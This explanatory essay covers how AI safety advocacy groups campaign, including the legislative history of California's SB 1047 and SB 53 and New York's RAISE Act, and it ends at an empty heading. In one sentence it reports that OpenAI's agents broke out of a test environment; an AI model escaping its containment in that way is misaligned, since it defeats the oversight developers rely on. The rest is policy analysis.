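# How AI safety advocacy groups campaign for rules and oversee them afterwards

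## What do AI safety advocacy groups do at each stage of rule-making?

AI safety advocacy groups are organisations outside government that try to change public policy to reduce severe risks from the most capable AI systems. Those risks include large cyberattacks, help for people who want to build weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of human control over systems that outperform people. For several years the groups campaigned for laws that did not yet exist. Britain still has no such law, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) to publish their plans for managing severe risks.

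AI safety advocacy groups now have to persuade somebody to make rules where none exist, and to see that officials apply existing rules and opponents do not undo them. One view is that these two jobs conflict, because confrontational tactics help win the first rules but later weaken a group's role in institutional oversight. Confrontational tactics publicly oppose a target, blame it or harm its interests, and institutional oversight is continuing supervision by a body with a legal mandate.

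### The main kinds of group

PauseAI is a protest group that wants a treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a February march in London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. Another march on 21 November drew roughly 1,000 people, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026), though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds".

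ControlAI's staff ask lawmakers for meetings, explain why they think superintelligence (AI powerful enough to escape all human control) could cause human extinction, and ask them to support the group's campaign publicly. By March 2026, its team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers (ControlAI, 2026).

Encode, an American group that began as a network of student volunteers, sponsors bills. In California an outside organisation can be a bill's formal sponsor, which in practice means helping to draft it, finding allies for it and defending it in committee, as Encode did for SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checks whether AI companies keep to the rules and to their own promises, and makes complaints when it believes they have not. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is an expert group close to ministries, and much of what it writes goes privately to a single policymaker.

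These labels describe each group's main work, but the groups do other things too. ControlAI also runs a public campaign, through which more than 30,000 people have contacted their lawmakers, and PauseAI's volunteers meet politicians. Da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* uses a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which "rebels" force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, "reformers" work inside institutions, and "change agents" organise ordinary citizens. It puts ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI among the change agents rather than the rebels, and describes PauseAI's marches as a way of showing politicians how many voters care. The post is a flattering self-description that asks for funding, but it also cautions against assuming that all protesters have the same purpose.

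### Five stages, from first notice to repeal

Andrews and Edwards (2004), reviewing research on American advocacy organisations, distinguished five kinds of influence: setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, winning favourable policies, monitoring and shaping implementation, and shifting the long-term priorities of political institutions. For AI rules, following the life of a law is more convenient. Someone draws attention to the issue, a legislature enacts a law, officials write the detailed rules and standards, a regulator supervises and enforces them, and eventually someone tries to revise or repeal the law.

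While a group is still trying to get an issue noticed, nobody takes a binding decision. Ministers, party leaders and committee chairs choose what deserves their time, and much of the competition for their attention happens in public. The group can offer them information, respectable signatories and a bill that is ready to introduce. It can also threaten them with embarrassment and, if enough voters care, lost votes.

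Britain was at this stage in the autumn of 2026. ControlAI drafted a bill to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills of this type rarely become law, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes them as a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers.

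ControlAI seems to have won its parliamentary support mostly through meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) counted 125 British parliamentarians, 32 of them in the devolved legislatures, who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers had also sent over 10,000 emails, but the study attributes only five to ten signatures to them. This seems to count against PauseAI's theory that politicians act when constituents write to them. But the estimate covers only signatures that came directly from the emails, and doesn't measure whether the emails made lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting or to sign after one.

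At the enactment stage, legislators and whoever can veto their work decide whether a bill or regulation becomes law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed a more demanding predecessor of SB 53. The final votes are public, but much of the text comes from private bargaining over amendments. An advocacy group sponsoring a bill can offer draft wording and a coalition that will support a compromise. It can also threaten to withdraw that support or to make a vote against the bill an election issue.

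Pressure may matter less when a bill comes to a vote than it did earlier. King, Dahlin and Cornwall (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, studied bills to give women the vote in the American states. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in the movement's tactics and organisation had less effect once a bill reached the vote. King and colleagues suggest this is because each step of the legislative process has stricter rules and larger consequences than the last, so a movement runs short of resources, and legislators who were happy to introduce a bill reconsider when it might pass.

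Statutes usually leave the hard details to agency staff and standards bodies or, in the EU, to independent experts who draft a code of practice overseen by the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models. Drafts often go out for consultation, but hardly anyone outside the field reads them. Advocacy groups can suggest wording, provide technical evidence and comment on successive drafts. They have little leverage over officials, since few newspapers will cover a definition in an annex, but they can alert a friendly legislator or publicise a clause that officials have quietly weakened.

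Regulators and prosecutors supervise companies and enforce the rules. In California, the state attorney general does this. They normally decide in private whether to open an investigation, and the public may hear of a case only when it ends in a penalty. Watchdog groups can give an understaffed regulator evidence it would not have gathered itself. They can also threaten publicity, a formal complaint and sometimes a lawsuit. All this requires a regulator with powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In November a parliamentary committee asked for a separate regulator able to halt dangerous training. Until one exists, a British watchdog that catches a developer breaking a safety promise can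 do little more than shame the company.

Rules can also be weakened or overturned. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the early successes of quiet, expert-led advocacy, then notes how fragile they were: President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its AI Act. The decision may lie with a legislature, a court or one president, so the public may see months of recorded debate or only a signature on a single afternoon. American states also risk pre-emption, in which federal law overrides their own. To defend a law, a group can offer proof that it works and threaten a fight with a coalition too broad to ignore.

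The claim about confrontation is plausible because of this sequence. Threats are most effective where elected politicians act in view of voters, and offers where a few officials settle technical text in private. Enforcement doesn't fit the pattern well, because a reluctant regulator may need pressure. The stages also don't happen in order everywhere. Britain set up an institute to test models before it had a law for the institute to apply, and Encode can be defending a statute in one American state while lobbying for a new one in another.

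### Insider or outsider, confrontational or cooperative

Advocacy groups can seek influence through an insider strategy, which means working directly and often privately with officials and legislators, or through an outsider strategy, which means applying public pressure. They also choose whether to confront their targets or cooperate with them. Arguments about tactics tend to merge these two choices, but a group can confront or cooperate under either strategy.

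CeSIA does cooperative insider work when it sends private notes to ministerial advisers. The Midas Project's formal legal complaints are insider work too, because they go directly to an official through an official procedure, but they accuse somebody of breaking the law. The letter to Burnham also used the standing of MPs and peers to press a government that did not want the bill.

Among groups working outside official channels in Britain, the most openly confrontational is Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report that draws on the Guardian, describes its activists bursting into a dinner at a luxury London hotel where an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia was due to speak. Outside pressure can also help politicians who already agree with a group. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, da Rui and Fournes write,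 the member of the European Parliament Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support, which a letter-writing campaign could provide.

One organisation can do several of these things in the same month. In February 2026 PauseAI's British branch marched on the AI companies' offices. Its activists also attended the Brussels conference, where Brando Benifei, a chief architect of the AI Act, argued that the code of practice could extend to models that companies use only internally. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the group hopes to work with him on that change. ControlAI's head, Miotti, likewise argues for a ban in the press article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and mentions in passing that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

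Advocacy groups can disagree with others without confronting them. MacIndoe (2010), in *Advocacy Organizations*, quotes a definition by Andrews and Edwards under which advocacy organisations make claims that would, if they succeeded, conflict with the interests or values of other groups. By that definition, even a polite memo has opponents. It also matters whom a group confronts. A march on Google does the regulator no harm and may strengthen its position, whereas a press release calling the regulator a coward attacks it directly.

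### Three claims in one

The view that confrontation wins rules and then hinders oversight contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others fail.

The opening claim is that confrontation makes first rules more likely or stronger. It would be supported if places with more confrontation passed more laws or stricter ones than places with similar politics and public opinion, or if legislators changed position after a confrontation and recorded it as their reason. It would be weakened if similar laws passed without any confrontation, or if confrontation drove undecided people away. If a campaign got heavy press coverage but changed no laws, that would support the narrower claim that confrontation attracts attention.

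Scholars disagree about how much advocacy of any kind influences legislators. *The Impact of Advocacy on Congressional Action* sets out both positions. Some researchers hold that organised groups have a strong effect because they control resources and information that politicians need. Others answer that politicians follow public opinion, because votes decide elections. This makes it hard to credit a protest with a new law, since growing public worry could have caused both.

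The next claim is that the same confrontation reduces a group's later influence on oversight. Researchers could test this by comparing groups with similar expertise and budgets to see whether the more confrontational ones got fewer meetings with regulators, had less of their wording adopted, or had more of their complaints ignored. The claim would be weaker if regulators treated the groups equally, or if they sought out the confrontational ones because they feared or needed them. Meetings alone are a poor measure of influence, because a group can attend every one and change nothing, and a complaint from a group that no official will meet can still start an investigation.

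Existing theories of advocacy are of limited help here. Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* examined every test of such theories in 25 leading journals between 2000 and 2018. Most of the 19 theories were much alike, attributing advocates' influence to politicians' worries about elections. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the staff of an AI regulator, who are not elected.

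The last claim, that groups should change tactics once a law is enacted, is advice that does not follow from the other two. A group that stops making threats may gain access to officials but lose the reason they listened to it. Officials may also remember the old tactics anyway, or a movement may do better if some groups keep up public pressure while others help draft rules. Evidence for the advice would have to show that groups that switched tactics then achieved more in oversight than similar groups that did not. The advice would be wrong if the laws they had campaigned for went unenforced or if the other groups did just as well.

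Successful movements alone can't show whether confrontation helps a campaign win. Transformer observes that successful movements, from women's suffrage to climate, have always contained people willing to be more confrontational. That may well be true, but failed movements may have contained them just as often. Suppose that 100 campaigns ask for a law and ten get it, and that eight of the ten winners used confrontation. If 72 of the 90 losers used it too, then eight of 80 confrontational campaigns succeeded and two of 20 quiet ones did, a success rate of one in ten for both. Claims about oversight have a worse version of this problem, because only groups whose law passed can take part in oversight, so groups whose confrontation sank the bill are left out of the comparison.

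Timing is also an unreliable guide to whether campaigners influenced a decision. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. That was nine days after PauseAI's November march and less than three months after the letter from MPs and peers. But OpenAI's agents had also broken out of a test environment that summer, an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a public warning about extinction, and an AI-assisted cyberattack had just hit a government department. These events may have influenced the prime minister, and they were also drawing people to the marches. srednja.hr reported that PauseAI gained 681 volunteers in the week of the engineer's warning.

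## How were the first American laws on advanced AI won?

In both California and New York, the legislature was easier to persuade than the governor. California needed two attempts to make the first American law aimed at the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) after negotiating it down to something close to SB 53.

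### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three groups sponsored it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, contributed technical knowledge, and Encode contributed volunteers. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group from outside the AI safety world, wanted the state to build a public computing cluster called CalCompute, so the bill included that.

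Much of the argument was about what the state could do before a model had harmed anyone. An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance to developers, and would have let the state act against a developer that fell short even if nothing had gone wrong. In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this approach too rigid for a field whose safety methods were still being researched. By then the Assembly had removed the division from the bill and limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, adopting many of Anthropic's amendments.

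That letter was more guarded than the endorsement some accounts take it for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He still objected to the rules for audits, the attorney general's power to seek injunctions, the customer checks required of cloud providers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

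OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener on the same day, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models and that a state law would drive companies and engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the required safety plans, the attorney general's role and a proposed state board only to argue that federal agencies should handle weapons risks.

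Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta warned that the bill would make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. Several of California's members of Congress did the same, and another letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), described "substantial problems" even after the August amendments. Elon Musk of xAI was the only head of a frontier developer to endorse the bill.

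Supporters campaigned in public as well as in the Capitol. Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found 62% of Californians in favour and 25% against. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly on the other side, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition.

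The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August with 48 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom's veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes at length, gave two main reasons. The first was that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored where and how people used them. That reason is hard to reconcile with his later signing of SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues. The second was that the bill didn't rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." On the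 day of the veto, he announced a panel of experts to supply the analysis.

### The governor's expert panel

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had argued publicly against SB 1047, so it was harder to dismiss the panel as biased towards the bill's supporters.

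The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025, and the safety groups disagreed about it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported that some of them backed the panel's proposals, such as third-party audits to assess a model's risks, while other critics of the industry wanted tougher compliance rules. Groups that accepted the draft could later ask Newsom to sign a bill built on his own experts' advice, but they would start negotiating from more modest demands than those in SB 1047.

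The panel's final report of 17 June had the motto "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill. The panel reasoned that frontier developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and that the tobacco industry had shown what happens when companies keep such knowledge to themselves. It therefore recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments and safety measures and report serious incidents, and that employees be protected when they reveal dangers that don't violate existing law. It also recommended that officials be able to revise the thresholds that decide which models a law covers.

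### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, containing CalCompute and whistleblower protections. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May, before Wiener added the parts that the industry would fight over. Three weeks after the panel's final report, he announced those additions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. They were duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

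The sponsors now used the panel's own words to argue for the bill. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project and its allies pair each main requirement with a passage from the panel's report. This was a typical insider tactic, and it made a veto awkward for Newsom because he had commissioned the advice himself. The same document lists nearly 50 supporting organisations, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party, Common Sense Media and The Midas Project. PauseAI and ControlAI are not on the list.

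In late August and early September, legislators cut the bill back "to address opposition concerns", as the Assembly committee put it. They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of models used inside a company confidential, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a "catastrophic" event from 100 people dead or seriously injured to more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had questioned the higher number at a hearing.

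It isn't clear who asked for which cut. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part. He said that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade association. But Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say who had made individual edits, or why.

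Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. KQED (2025) noted that no other large AI company had yet done so. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This description of SB 1047 is harsher than the one in Anthropic's 2024 letter, which approved of letting companies decide the details of their safety plans. In its 2025 endorsement, Anthropic also asked for more than SB 53 contained, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules.

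OpenAI did not repeat its outright opposition. It wrote to Newsom that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state law. SB 53 lets officials accept an equivalent federal system for incident reporting, but not for the other duties. Google took no public position. After the bill passed the legislature, Meta called it a step in the right direction while setting up a political fund to resist state regulation.

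Trade associations were more hostile. The Senate's list of opponents names eight organisations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and its list of arguments includes a long letter from another group, the Chamber of Progress. In the letter, the group attacks a $100 million threshold for computing costs that isn't in the final bill, so at least part of the letter concerns an older draft. The Assembly committee also warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

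The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text of SB 53. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to the San Francisco Public Press, five companies qualified as large frontier developers in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

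The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

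A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models used only internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

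All frontier developers, large or not, must publish basic facts about each new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If they find an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. They may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel.

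Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or breaking its own safety framework. The penalties are for these violations and not for causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press misread the clause when it divided the $1 million maximum by 50 deaths to get $20,000 a life. A company could owe a penalty for breaking its framework even if nobody was hurt, and it could owe nothing after a disaster if it had followed its framework, however weak.

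### What the sponsors gave up and what they gained

The table compares the statute with the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom, as printed in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test each covered model before use or release, and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | No prescribed tests; large developers summarise the assessments that their own frameworks call for |
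| Shutdown | Developers must be able to halt training and every copy they control | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report for the public | No requirement |
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care; the attorney general can seek damages and injunctions | No new duty of care or claim for damages |
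| Published frameworks | A redacted safety plan for the public; the attorney general can read the full text | A redacted framework for the public; no right for the state to read the rest |
| Incident reports | 72 hours from learning of an incident, or of facts that make one reasonably likely | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or suffers injury |
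| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Only employees whose job concerns critical safety incidents |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, if a breach causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| New public body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

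The sponsors gave up nearly every provision that would have let the state block a particular model's release or verify what a company said about itself. They also gave up much of the deterrence. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing for a model could have faced a penalty of $20 million for a first harmful violation and $60 million for a later one.

The advocacy groups did gain some things in SB 53. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing document, whereas SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for breaches that caused or threatened harm. The public gets a summary of risk assessments with every new frontier model, while SB 1047 would have provided a safety plan and a yearly audit report. SB 53 also sets up regular reporting on internal use and lets ordinary people report incidents. These provisions suit watchdog groups fairly well, because anyone can compare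 a company's published promises with its conduct. But the incident reports and internal assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders will see only an anonymised yearly incident summary.

The rule on reporting stolen model weights shows how much a small amendment can matter. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who steals them can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with existential risk, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities. Under the September wording, a developer need not report a theft until it has led to death or injury, which is too late for an early warning.

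### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Its sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, wrote a tougher bill. It barred developers from releasing unsafe models, gave officials access to most of the redacted parts of safety plans, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Trade groups including Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised it.

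Hochul responded by proposing to replace the bill's whole text with that of California's SB 53, nearly word for word. In New York a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year, which gives her great power over the wording. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated her proposal as her best offer and legislators refused it. The two sides eventually agreed to use California's text as a base and strengthen it in a few places.

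Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had happened, almost the same rule as in the vetoed SB 1047. Safety plans would have to explain in "detail" how a developer "handles" risks, while California requires only an explanation of how it "approaches" them. A new state office would oversee the law. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered rich start-ups and Chinese companies with little revenue. Bores said the result proved that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling", but it nearly was, because it gave Hochul a respectable alternative that the industry could already accept.

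### Why did SB 53 succeed?

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, argues that SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could pass. She says the earlier bill made legislators familiar with the subject, gave Encode a working relationship with Wiener's office, built a coalition and caught Newsom's attention, which led to the panel. Advocates have an obvious reason to describe a defeat as groundwork, but the bill's connection to the panel is well documented. Newsom set up the panel in response to the bill, and Wiener used its report to write the new one. Newsom also wrote in his veto message that safety rules were necessary, which made it harder for him to reject a second bill that followed his experts' advice.

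Another version of this explanation is that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate. Opposition fell from 165 registered organisations to a handful, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's restraint. But a modest bill might have attracted little opposition in 2024 as well. Anthropic wrote at the time that SB 1047 had drawn so much opposition partly because its proponents had, until very late, paid too little attention to limiting unnecessary burdens. If that's right, the fight over SB 1047 may have delayed the sponsors by a year.

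Much of the bill's content came from the panel and the sponsors' bargaining. Disclosure, incident reports and broader whistleblower protection come from the panel's report. Revanur says that Encode's presence in the negotiations secured the rules on companies' internal use of their models, which matter more as companies keep their strongest models to themselves. The panel had raised internal use too, so Encode's share of the credit is hard to measure. The panel also favoured third-party assessment and thresholds that officials could revise, but legislators removed the audits and the attorney general's power to revise the thresholds.

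That pattern supports the explanation that SB 53 passed because the industry could accept it. By September 2025, none of the objections remaining in Anthropic's 2024 letter applied to SB 53, which has no audits, no general power to seek injunctions, no checks on cloud customers, and a longer reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower protections than the 2024 bill. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did. But acceptance was far from universal, and the bill's weakness alone can't explain why California passed a law at all, since the companies would have been at least as comfortable without one.

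The votes suggest that SB 53's weaker text was needed to persuade Governor Newsom, not the legislature. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 passed comfortably, with 29 votes each in the final Senate vote and support in the Assembly rising from 48 to 57. In New York, too, the governor demanded a weaker version of the bill that legislators had passed.

The explanations are compatible. The fight over SB 1047 and the panel that followed it best explain why Newsom had a bill to sign, and the industry's objections best explain why it was so mild. Legislators never sent him the July version, with audits and a $10 million penalty, so the public documents don't show whether he would have signed that too. The drafts and comments exchanged between July and 5 September might show this. New York isn't an independent test, since Hochul started from California's text. Other things had also changed: the panel found stronger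 evidence of danger in June than in March, and in July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI.

How far this counts as a success for confrontation depends on what one counts as confrontation. The SB 1047 campaign publicly pitted its sponsors against most of the industry, but their main tools were a bill, a coalition, endorsements and a poll. In 2025 they relied more on the panel's report and on negotiation. When OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel that year, a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner, and the story spread widely online. Revanur denounced the intimidation but kept her criticism measured, because Encode expected to face the company's lobbyists in one state after another.

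## Does confrontation help to win new rules?

Confrontation is good at getting an issue noticed, but there is much less evidence that it gets laws passed or makes their wording stricter. The campaigns for SB 1047 and SB 53 can't settle the question, because their sponsors relied mainly on coalitions and negotiation. The movements for civil rights, women's rights and action on climate change provide better evidence, although most of it is only about how people feel about a group after hearing of its protests.

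### Why some groups want public pressure

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued for confrontation in 2023. She said many people in AI safety were already seeking influence inside companies and governments, but hardly anyone was pressuring those institutions from outside. Her model was the animal welfare movement, in which the Humane League attacked the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while the Good Food Institute praised Tyson for investing in a start-up that made meat without slaughter. In her view, companies make voluntary promises when refusing would hurt them more, so someone has to raise the consequences of refusal.

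Elmore expected a demand for a pause to help even if no pause followed. Milder rules would look moderate by comparison, and the burden would shift to companies to prove that their systems were safe. Politicians would also find it easier to resist the industry's lobbyists if they could point to polls, letters and marches. (In 2023 polls, between 51% and 61% of Americans supported a pause.) She wanted protesters to show legislators what people wanted the law to achieve, and to leave the drafting to others.

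The growth of industry lobbying has strengthened this argument. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed by the spring of 2026 to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI can't spend on that scale, but it may be able to mobilise voters. Joseph Miller, who leads its British branch, is encouraged by the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying of members of Parliament with a popular movement. That campaign's committee formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Transformer points out that this pace would be too slow for people who expect AI to match human abilities soon.

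ControlAI puts less weight on pressure. Its Direct Institutional Plan is based on the view that most lawmakers have done nothing about superintelligence because nobody has plainly explained the danger to them. The group explains it in briefings, and politicians can then see that colleagues have already signed and that some voters care. The approach is polite, but the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants is far more radical than anything in SB 53.

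### Why others fear a backlash

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, thinks AI safety should not try to become a popular movement. He sees its main assets as the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run movement could ruin both. He has written that serious organisations would suffer from "association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects that the demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, would displace measures against extinction risk from any legislation that passed.

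Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, has a similar fear about alliances with the wider opposition to AI. He told Transformer that passionate people who understand the subject poorly would overwhelm the safety groups, and cited the quarrel over data centres' water use as an example.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an American advocacy group, answers that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. The result supports Leicht's prediction that a mass movement would be about something else, but it also supports McCoy's case, because it suggests that campaigners may need allies to get extinction risk into a bill at all.

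AI safety could also become the cause of one political party. Felix de Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, shares this worry, having seen it happen to climate change in America. But avoiding street protests doesn't remove the risk. Safety advocates worked quietly with the Biden administration on its executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded.

### What AI protests have achieved so far

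AI protests have been small. Elmore has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In March 2026, protesters at a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office to ask chief executives to commit to a pause if all their rivals did the same. Transformer put the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The London marches that year were bigger, but the largest drew only about 1,000 people.

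In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Michaël Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had found a short PauseAI demonstration too easy to ignore, and thought putting pressure on a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". The strikers, who targeted companies rather than governments, won coverage in the press and online, but the companies kept building more capable models.

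The strikes may have done more for the movement itself. Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco march, where the speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, argued in a 2025 report that movements "could be critical" in making AI companies and politicians act with caution. That prediction is plausible only if AI protest works as protest has worked elsewhere.

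So far AI protests have produced publicity, recruits and some contact with politicians, but it is hard to trace any clause in an AI law to a march or a hunger strike. PauseAI was not among the listed supporters of SB 53, and the British government has rejected a ban on superintelligence.

The costs are just as hard to measure. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist from Stop AI, another protest group. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, and it and Stop AI had both condemned violence after the earlier threat. No group chose either act as a tactic, but such events could make Leicht's fear come true.

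### How radicals affect moderates

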